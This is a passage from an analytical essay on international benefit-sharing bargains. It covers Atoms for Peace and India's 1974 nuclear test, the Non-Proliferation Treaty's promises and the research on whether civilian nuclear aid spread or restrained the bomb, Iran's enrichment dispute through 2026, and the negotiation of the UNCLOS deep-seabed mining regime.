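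Meanwhile, eight countries drafted the agency's statute: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Apart from the leading atomic powers, they were mostly uranium producers. An early American draft treated the agency more as a broker than as a bank, and a British draft made it mainly a clearing house for information. The final text allowed for both roles.

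The drafters also considered giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, which would have made the agency rather like the business trust Gromyko had complained about in 1947. They dropped the idea because experts told them contributions would be too hard to value. After other governments objected that they had no say, the drafting group admitted the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil.

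Eisenhower's *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute* (1956) still described his plan as one for joint contributions from material "stockpiled for war". The IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957 with the legal power to hold such material, but the nuclear states never agreed to fill its stockpile. Bilateral agreements had probably removed much of the reason for one, since countries could get fuel directly from the United States, which had little reason to let an international agency take the credit.

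### The forecasts and the power stations

Eisenhower told the General Assembly that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and had already been proved. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". A citizens' panel led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney gave Congress a more careful forecast. As *Time* reported, the panel ruled out atomic cars and airliners, but it thought that nuclear plants might compete with conventional ones by 1965 and that foreign sales of power reactors could be worth $30 billion. It wanted a timetable for delivering plants to poor countries, which it said needed them far more than the United States did.

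Government planners were less hopeful in private. The Arms Control Association article quotes an official assessment that American programmes were "unlikely to produce economically competitive atomic power for a decade or more". This was one reason Washington began with training, information and research reactors.

By the end of 1974, twenty-one years after the speech, three developing countries had operating nuclear power stations. India had three reactors, and Pakistan and Argentina had one each. Together the five reactors could generate roughly 1,000 megawatts, less than one percent of what McKinney's panel had expected the United States alone to have by 1980. Only two of them, both at Tarapur in India, were American.

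Developing countries quickly received other useful things, including laboratories, isotopes and trained physicists. But Eisenhower had promised abundant electricity in his 1953 speech, and a country that discounted the future at even five percent a year would have been right to put very little value on that promise at the time.

### India's reactor

India received more help than most countries. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic programme, lobbied hard for India to be the first country to receive American nuclear material under the new policy. Canada had agreed to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, on generous financial terms. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so India needed no enrichment plant, but it did need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to sustain a chain reaction. In February 1955, according to the Arms Control Association article, the United States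 sold India ten tons of heavy water, four years before the reactor was ready.

American officials were in a hurry because they expected Moscow and Beijing to pay more attention to India after Stalin's death, and they wanted to please the Indian government.

In return, India pledged to Canada and the United States that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. No international inspectors checked what happened at CIRUS. Bhabha disliked inspection in general. In May 1955 he turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards. He called those safeguards "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions", but American officials insisted on international safeguards for any such sale. Earlier that year Bhabha had asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, and Washington had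 refused.

These requests might have raised suspicions, but officials apparently never thought Bhabha wanted a bomb. At least one adviser, the physicist Isidor Rabi, saw the general danger. In September 1955 he told the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into "the weapons business" once it had some plutonium.

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) says the controls were loose because American planners worried mainly about diversions large enough for a knockout blow, meaning material for hundreds of bombs or more. A research reactor could not produce that much, but it could produce enough for one bomb, which would matter a great deal to India's neighbours.

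India built its own plant at Trombay to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, borrowing an idea that American engineers had promoted for digging canals and harbours. A nuclear device for moving earth works in much the same way as a bomb, and Canada and the United States did not accept that the pledge allowed such explosions.

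May (2004) writes that Atoms for Peace unwittingly assisted the Indian and Israeli weapons programmes, but that both would have succeeded eventually without it. The Arms Control Association article agrees with critics that India's road to the bomb would have been "much rockier" without Atoms for Peace. The two judgements are compatible. India had able scientists and a government that wanted to keep its options open, so it could probably have built its own reactor, but later and at greater cost.

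In India's case, the suppliers delivered first, reversing the order of Baruch's plan. By 1974 they could not take back the reactor, the plutonium or the training, and could only be stricter about future sales. As Gilinsky recounts, the suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, mainly to control transfers of plants that separate plutonium, and in 1978 Congress made full IAEA inspection a condition of American nuclear exports.

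### Who got the help?

If the aim was to reward restraint, suppliers should have favoured countries that had renounced the bomb. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that governments mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies helped other democracies. It found very little support for the idea that suppliers acted to uphold norms against the spread of nuclear weapons.

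In his earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann reports that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that countries legally committed to forgoing them were less likely to receive it. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of a bargain. Some of the pattern may reflect demand, since a government that wants a bomb has extra reasons to seek reactors. The data also cover every supplier over half a century, not just Eisenhower's programme, and a signed agreement may lead to a power station or to very little.

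Even so, the pattern fits what American officials wrote at the time. The aims of the export policy that Eisenhower approved in March 1955 included maintaining American leadership, reducing Soviet influence and securing access to foreign uranium. Officials may well also have sincerely wanted to spread the benefits of nuclear technology. But a government that receives a reactor because it is a useful friend has little reason to think it will be refused another if it starts a weapons programme. By Drezner's definition, an inducement requires a clear demand in return for the benefit, so much of Atoms for Peace was closer to aid.

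### The four tests

Atoms for Peace failed as an offer to the Soviet Union because neither side showed restraint, and the other tests hardly change that verdict. Moscow rejected the fuel bank in 1954 and later joined an agency with a different purpose. It received a seat on the governing board and some scientific contact with the West, but it had never been promised much wealth. The Soviet Union could build its own reactors and had client states to supply, so Washington had little to offer that Moscow could not get alone.

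The recipients accepted eagerly and got training and research equipment within a few years, but most were still waiting for nuclear electricity in the mid-1970s. Most appear to have kept the narrow promise not to use the supplied goods to make weapons. India is the clearest exception, and the Arms Control Association article says Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help to military uses.

It is much harder to say whether the benefits caused any of this restraint. Many recipients, including Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, had no nuclear programme before the Americans began promoting one, so at first they had no weapons work to give up. Until the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, suppliers also did not generally ask them to renounce nuclear weapons.

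## Did sharing nuclear energy keep states from building bombs?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear energy in exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins without nuclear weapons and promises not to acquire them.

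### What each side promised

Articles II and III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's official text, set out the recipients' main duties. Article II bars them from making or acquiring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or seeking help in making them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

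Article III also bars exporters from selling nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states without safeguards. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that these safeguards had to cover the goods sold but not the buyer's other plants. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, could therefore keep buying while running uninspected facilities. The main suppliers closed this gap as a group only in 1992 and 1993, so for more than twenty years a state could get part of the reward without showing the restraint.

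In return for their pledge, Article IV recognises the members' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must do so, with consideration for the needs of poorer regions. The article doesn't require anyone to deliver a specific reactor or meet a deadline. Article V adds a promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. In Article VI, all members, including the five, commit to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, also without a deadline.

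Disarmament was a large part of what non-nuclear states were promised in return for not building bombs. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2009), they expected the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate away their arsenals over the long term, so that all treaty members would eventually be equal. American memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* record the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

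The countries best able to build a bomb asked instead for protection of nuclear industries they could largely build themselves. Timerbaev recounts that West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland worried that inspectors would hamper these industries or steal commercial secrets, and that they obtained a clause against such interference. Moscow cared most about keeping West Germany away from the bomb. A Soviet foreign policy paper of January 1967 described this as a central purpose of the treaty.

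The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty could indefinitely put off sharing nuclear technology and disarming. A recipient could also spend decades acquiring reactors and trained staff, then leave under Article X on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### The promise of peaceful explosions

Article V was a promise to share a technology that barely existed. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union expected to use nuclear explosives for heavy construction. A device buried at the right depth throws out the earth above it and leaves a crater, so a row of them might dig a canal or a harbour. A device fired much deeper shatters the rock without breaking the surface, which might release trapped natural gas or create a space for storing oil.

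The American programme, Project Plowshare, tried both methods. In 1962 its Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater almost 400 metres across. In 1967 its Gasbuggy test fractured gas-bearing rock in New Mexico. The US government was also studying whether nuclear explosives could dig a new canal across Central America.

This created a problem for the treaty's drafters, because a device that can dig a harbour can also serve as a weapon. Brazil and India wanted non-nuclear states to remain free to develop peaceful explosives. The two superpowers insisted on banning them, which is why Article II covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. States giving up the devices then wanted a guarantee that they would still get the canals and the gas. Mexico led the effort to turn this guarantee into a binding article.

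The terms were more specific than those of Article IV. Non-nuclear members would get the benefits without discrimination, either through an international body or directly from a nuclear power. The price of the explosives would be "as low as possible" and exclude research and development costs, so American and Soviet taxpayers would have subsidised every customer. Negotiations on the details were to begin as soon as possible after the treaty took effect.

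Article V also dealt with dual use better than Article IV did. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear explosives or control of them, so a nuclear power would have had to bring the device and detonate it itself. The recipient would have gained a harbour, for example, without learning how to build a bomb. A reactor supplied under Article IV, by contrast, leaves the recipient with plutonium and trained staff.

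Peaceful nuclear explosions disappointed their promoters. The 1963 treaty against atmospheric testing forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which was hard to avoid when digging a canal. The gas from the American tests was radioactive, and none of it reached households. In 1970 a presidential commission advised against relying on nuclear explosives for the canal. The United States set off its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1973. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred, but stopped in 1988.

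The promise lapsed along with the technology. The IAEA drew up guidelines for observing peaceful explosions, but governments never concluded the special agreement that Article V called for, and no nuclear state ever carried out an explosion for a non-nuclear member. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, forbids any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", including peaceful ones (Article I, printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). At their 2000 review conference, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in the light of this ban. The ban has still not entered into force, and its members could in principle agree to permit peaceful explosions later, but nobody is preparing to supply them.

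The states that were promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions never received them, but they lost very little because the technology turned out to have little value. It failed before anyone could test whether the nuclear powers would keep their word. The promise still gave treaty members a reason to accept a ban on all nuclear explosives. Under that ban, they could not justify a test as a peaceful explosion, as India, which was outside the treaty, did in 1974.

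### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Article IV has lasted much longer, and researchers disagree about its effect. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed the same cooperation agreements he had used to study suppliers' motives. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded from these results, and from case studies of India and Pakistan, that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

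If he is right, the bargain partly undermines itself, because civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to build. A state that has received this help gives up a more attainable weapon by holding back, so the help raises L, the loss from restraint, as well as B.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, since Fuhrmann's earlier work found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology. The political scientist Nicholas Miller adds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that more than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

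Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, responded to Fuhrmann in the journal that published his article. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has linked the spread of the bomb to a narrower kind of help he calls sensitive assistance, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). The difference matters for Article IV because, if only sensitive assistance is dangerous, suppliers can share reactors freely and hold back a few kinds of plant. They would have nothing safe to share if training and research reactors were dangerous too.

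Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied aid from the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which is probably the closest thing to a direct reward under the treaty. According to Miller's summary, states that received aid related to the fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to used fuel) were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. This finding has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's, because governments choose which projects to ask for.

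### What changes when a country builds power stations

Miller counted power reactors instead of agreements. His main dataset has one entry per country per year from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. He treated a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction.

| What Miller compared | With an energy programme | Without one |
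|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but it rests on about fifteen starts, four in 780 country-years with an energy programme and eleven in 5,418 without. If only running reactors count, the order reverses, with starts in 0.17 percent of country-years with a reactor and 0.25 percent of those without. The 0.17 percent comes from a single country, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

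Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, using three measures of energy programmes and different sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any model. In a model that controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

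With so few events, Miller's models could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction, and he acknowledges their limited statistical power. The comparison in the second row also depends heavily on how one country is classified. If North Korea, where a consortium briefly worked on power reactors, counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 5 of 10 and 2 of 7. Miller also leaves out research reactors, because he wanted to study electricity programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor, so his method excludes the type of help that contributed most to proliferation in the best-known case.

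His explanation, in the lower half of the table, is that a weapons programme is harder to hide beside an energy programme, which buys equipment abroad, occupies large visible sites and usually admits inspectors. The figures on intelligence come from sixty declassified assessments of fifteen countries, which may not be a fair sample. American analysts overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors much more often than those of other countries, in 48 percent of assessments against 15 percent, so the figures do not show that analysts judged them more accurately. Even exaggerated suspicion, though, is a problem for a government hoping to build a bomb in secret.

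Dependence on foreign suppliers is the other part of the explanation. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, and when Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that depends on imported fuel can lose it, and much of its electricity, if it is caught trying to build a bomb.

Sweden's case shows how sharing nuclear energy can help keep a state from building a bomb. In the late 1940s Sweden planned an energy programme that would produce plutonium for weapons as a side effect. But its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that a different type of reactor, running on enriched uranium from the United States, made more financial sense. Washington kept the price of that fuel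 low to encourage such choices. The fuel came with American inspections and made Sweden dependent on a supplier that opposed a Swedish bomb.

Taiwan and South Korea began nuclear energy programmes in the 1970s, shortly after they had started weapons programmes. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada and the United States both threatened South Korea's supply of reactors. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though the United States had also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid. Miller calls such allies easy cases for his argument.

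Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. A training course or a research reactor passes on knowledge that the supplier cannot take back, and the recipient loses little if the next course is cancelled. A power station needs fuel for decades, and the supplier can withhold it. This arrangement resembles the small, matching instalments in Powell's model of bargaining, because the recipient keeps receiving fuel only as long as it keeps its word.

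### The case that the bargain worked

Defenders of the treaty point first to the number of nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, whereas some forecasters in the 1960s expected 25 to 30 within twenty years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *Major Proposals Strengthen Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2005) argues that dozens more states might have the bomb without the treaty and the measures around it. It credits the treaty and effective diplomacy with leading Argentina, Brazil, Sweden and Libya to abandon their nuclear ambitions.

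NPT membership also grew steadily, from 97 states at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019). South Africa joined in 1991, China and France in 1992, and Argentina in 1995. About 190 states belong today. Even Nuclear Policy 101, which is harshly critical of Atoms for Peace, accepts that the treaty has helped keep the bomb from spreading to more states.

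The strongest version of this argument rests on security, not reactors. A government may be willing to go without a bomb as long as its neighbours do too, and inspections under the treaty give it some assurance that they are doing so. On this view, members benefit mainly from each other's restraint. This benefit is immediate and grows as more states join. That would explain why countries with no interest in nuclear power signed.

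The success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not necessarily show that benefit sharing worked. About 190 states are members, but only 31 countries had working nuclear power stations in 2017, including the five recognized nuclear powers as well as India and Pakistan, which never joined. The great majority of members have received no nuclear electricity and still have not built a bomb. Many had neither the means to build one nor an enemy that gave them a reason to.

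For states that could have built a bomb but did not, alliances are often a simpler explanation than shared nuclear energy. Japan has had American protection, a public opposed to nuclear weapons and a large nuclear energy industry that depends on imported uranium, and Miller admits that these influences are hard to separate. South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany also depended on the United States for their defence. Sweden is not clearly a success for the treaty either, because its growing dependence on American technology began before the treaty existed.

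None of the three studies directly tests whether the promise of nuclear energy kept states from building bombs. But if civilian nuclear power were a strong reward, countries that had it should have been much less likely to seek weapons than similar countries without it. Miller's estimates of this difference are close to zero.

### Who may enrich uranium?

Some governments want to make their own nuclear fuel because buying it gives suppliers power over them. Article IV does not mention enrichment, but Iran claims that its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment and that denying it would be discrimination. The United States and its allies reply that the right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", and that a government therefore cannot rely on it without showing that its programme is peaceful.

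The argument has recently turned to percentage limits on enrichment. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (December 2026) reported that, according to Iran's mission in Vienna, neither the treaty nor any other binding instrument caps enrichment at 3 percent. Iran is right about the treaty, and 3 percent is slightly below the level a typical power reactor uses. The claim about other instruments is more doubtful. In 2006 the Security Council required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. Its resolutions were suspended under a 2015 nuclear deal and restored in 2025, though Iran disputes their validity.

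Iran has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and enrichment is hard to justify economically for such a small programme. A government that expects its foreign suppliers to cut it off may still think enrichment is worth the cost. But an enrichment plant that ends its dependence on those suppliers also removes their leverage over it. Other countries have wanted this independence too. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes.

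Suppliers have responded by narrowing what they share. In the 1970s the United States blocked exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stricter safeguards on them. More recently it has asked some buyers to renounce both technologies publicly, a condition known as the "gold standard". Miller advises against insisting on it, because buyers can turn to Russia instead. A country that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 expecting "the fullest possible exchange" may see such conditions as new terms added after it had agreed. Herrera, Kulkarni and Garrido (2023) list obstacles to peaceful technology and the lack of disarmament among the main complaints of developing countries.

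Iran's place in the treaty is now uncertain. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including Bushehr. But Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites as of 19 November 2026. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers action there unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and hold vetoes.

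Iran still remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving, arguing that membership now only harmed Iran. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from above. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) quotes him as saying that Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that merely debating an exit could bring further harm. He describes staying as a way to avoid punishment and does not mention reactors. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that in late November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided on one.

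The dispute also dominated the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional issues had also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Members' legal duties remain the same because they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

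### The four tests

Almost every state accepted the offer in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had the strongest reasons to want a bomb, never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The benefits were spread unevenly. Members with money and good relations with a supplier could buy reactors, and many others received training and medical isotopes. No member received a peaceful nuclear explosion. Timerbaev puts the American and Soviet arsenals at 60,000 to 80,000 warheads at their peak. They shrank greatly after the Cold War, but all five nuclear powers still have the bomb.

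Most recipients showed restraint. Miller codes Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Iran as having pursued weapons while they were members, and only North Korea succeeded.

The benefits of shared nuclear energy probably caused a small but important part of that restraint. The best evidence comes from Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, which had the means to pursue a bomb and feared losing foreign technology or fuel. In each case the supplier was also a friend or protector, and its ability to cut off supply mattered more than the promise of future wealth.

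## Why did industrial states reject the plan to share deep-seabed wealth?

Lumps of metal ore about the size of potatoes lie loose on parts of the ocean floor, mostly several kilometres down. These polymetallic nodules consist largely of manganese and iron, with smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt. A British expedition found them in the 1870s, but hardly anyone thought of mining them until after the Second World War.

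The American engineer John Mero argued for mining the seabed in his 1965 book *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*. He estimated how much metal the Pacific's nodules contained and how long it would last at the rate the world used it in 1960.

| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply | Years of supply from known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
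| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |

Mero also thought that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. But the tonnages covered the whole Pacific, including nodules that nobody could profitably lift. By his own figures, an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce three times as much manganese and twice as much cobalt as the country used, and that glut would push prices down.

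### Pardo's proposal

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, read out Mero's figures in New York on the morning of 1 November 1967. The record of his speech, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), shows that he expected large-scale mining within about a decade. Pardo said that existing law encouraged countries with the right technology to take whatever they could occupy. He predicted a scramble for the ocean floor greater than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, with military bases following the miners. An American congressman had already asked "why the rush?" about the Maltese initiative.

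Pardo wanted the General Assembly to declare the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind, and then to negotiate a treaty creating an agency to manage it. He quoted a conference of lawyers that had already used the phrase that July. He estimated that if states created the agency by 1970, it could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975 and have $5 billion left for poor countries.

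That estimate assumed narrow national limits, which would have left much offshore oil to the agency. Coastal states, many of them poor, later claimed the resources out to 200 miles. Their claims covered most of the oil and gas, leaving mainly nodules as the common heritage.

Unlike the nuclear bargains, the seabed plan required the industrial states both to limit their mining and to share the wealth from it. States without mining technology would receive a share and had no seabed mines of their own to give up.

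In return for sharing the wealth, industrial states stood to gain undisputed claims to mine sites. This mattered to investors, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine needs to know that no rival can mine the same site. Multinational Monitor (1978) described several international consortia that were ready for trials in the Pacific, but according to an American government report it quoted, political uncertainties "must be removed" first.

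The General Assembly asked for restraint before it had worked out what to offer in return. On 15 December 1969 it adopted a resolution declaring that states and companies were bound not to exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The vote was 62 to 28 with 28 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), so barely half of the participating states supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it, and such resolutions do not bind states.

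A year later, on 17 December 1970, the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that called the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions. This time the United States voted in favour, but it understood the phrase differently from most developing countries. According to an August 1975 newspaper article in the CIA's files, Washington held that the "common heritage" referred to the benefits of the seas, and that everyone should have access to seabed mining. Peru's delegate told the Americans the following year that developing countries believed the area "must be jointly managed".

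### What Kissinger offered in 1976

In 1970 the Assembly also decided that a conference on the law of the sea, which opened in December 1973, would cover the seabed along with many other subjects. The GAO (1977), the auditing office of the United States Congress, listed fishing, pollution, scientific research and passage through straits among them. A single treaty was to cover all the subjects, including the seabed.

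This gave poorer states something to bargain with. Many countries wanted to extend their territorial waters to 12 miles, which would have put straits such as Gibraltar under the control of bordering states. The American navy wanted its submarines to pass through them submerged and its aircraft to fly over them. In April 1976, *Telegram 85109 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* instructed the embassy in Madrid to stress that Washington could not accept a treaty without these rights. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, could hold up the whole treaty until it got acceptable terms on the seabed.

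The telegram also summarised a new American proposal on mining. Each company would put forward two sites, one for itself and one for an international authority or a developing country. The authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. The United States would accept revenue sharing, mainly for the poorest countries, and a temporary limit on production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

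Developing countries objected that a reserved site was of no use to an Enterprise without money or equipment. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, accepted the point and on 1 September 1976 proposed a way to finance the Enterprise so that it could start mining at about the same time as private firms. He also offered technology transfer and a review after perhaps 25 years. In exchange, he wanted guaranteed access for states and their companies. In *Secretary Kissinger Discusses U.S. Position on Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), Kissinger said that the United States had "practically a monopoly" of the technology and was agreeing to put all of it under an international regime.

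Kissinger explained the disagreement in terms close to Baldwin's distinction between promises and threats. The countries with the technology started from complete freedom to mine, so they saw any limit they accepted as a concession. Many developing countries believed the seabed already belonged to everyone and took the same concessions for granted. To them, when the United States warned that it would otherwise mine alone, it was threatening to take something they partly owned.

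The next day Kissinger met the delegates of Norway, Peru and Sri Lanka. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka said that others would see the offer as an attempt to buy access, "but you cannot buy ideology". Kissinger replied that the United States did not have to buy anything. He said that without a treaty, it would make agreements with a few countries to avoid naval clashes and then start mining.

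Pinto suggested a compromise that would give companies fairly automatic access to the seabed for 25 years, then switch to the system the Group of 77 preferred. Kissinger would not commit to that. He asked whether the first arrangement would expire or last until the parties renegotiated it, and pointed out that the United States would have a veto if renegotiation were required. Each side wanted to be sure of controlling the later period, when there might be substantial revenue to divide.

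That period was a long way off. Kissinger said the industry could not start before the late 1980s and would then need about 15 years to find out whether mining was profitable, so commercial production would have begun after 2000. The Enterprise's first mine would cost $400 million to $700 million, and the promise to help pay for it depended on Congress. Senator Claiborne Pell, who was at the meeting, said his "hair stood on end" when he heard the offer, because Congress would think it was financing competitors. In another State Department memorandum, the deputy secretary reported that Alan Greenspan, then the president's chief economic adviser, also had serious concerns about the Enterprise.

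Journalists asked Kissinger whether other countries might do better to wait for a new administration. He replied that there would not be one, but President Gerald Ford lost the election two months later.

### How Part XI was meant to work

The conference finished its text in 1982. Part XI and two annexes cover the deep seabed. Part XI gives mankind as a whole all rights to the minerals there, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts on mankind's behalf. Nobody may acquire rights to the minerals except under these rules.

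The convention kept Kissinger's two-site idea, which became known as the parallel system. The example mining application below shows how it would have worked, using the convention's rates and limits but invented figures for the mine and the nickel market.

A consortium surveys an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value, A and B, and gives the ISA all its data on both and a $500,000 fee. The ISA then has 45 days to choose which part to reserve. The consortium has good reason to divide the area fairly, since it does not know which part it will lose. The ISA reserves B for the Enterprise or a developing country, and the consortium signs a contract for A. It pays $1 million a year from then on, even before it starts mining.

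The consortium needs a production authorisation before it can mine. It plans to produce 39,000 tonnes of nickel a year, which is within the limit of 46,500 for a single operation. A separate ceiling applies to all seabed nickel production. In the first year of commercial production, the ceiling equals the previous five years' growth in world nickel consumption plus 60 percent of that year's growth. If consumption grows by 20,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling is 100,000 plus 12,000, or 112,000 tonnes.

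The ISA reserves 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, which leaves 74,000 for everyone else. Our consortium takes 39,000. A second consortium with the same plans would need more than the remaining 35,000, so it would have to wait a year for growth in consumption to add another 12,000. The ceiling protected exporters of nickel and the metals found with it, some of which were developing countries. It also limited the income available for sharing, so poorer states had differing interests.

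Once production starts, the consortium can pay in one of two ways. Under the simpler one, it owes 5 percent of the market value of its processed metals for ten years and 12 percent after that. If the metals are worth $500 million a year, the ISA receives $25 million annually at first and $60 million later. The other option combines a lower production charge with a share of the profits. The ISA would distribute the proceeds equitably, with particular attention to developing countries.

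If the Enterprise wanted to mine B but could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, the consortium had to sell it the technology used at A on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms. A developing country that wanted to mine B could also benefit from this duty, which lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If another firm owned the technology, the consortium had to either obtain that firm's assurance that it would sell the technology or stop using it.

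Member states would have lent the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guaranteed its debts for the other half, in proportion to their United Nations dues. If the mine had cost $700 million, Kissinger's upper figure, the United States, which paid a quarter of the regular budget, would have lent about $88 million and guaranteed the same amount. The consortium would have surveyed a site for a competitor and sold equipment to that competitor, while the consortium's government helped to pay for the mine.

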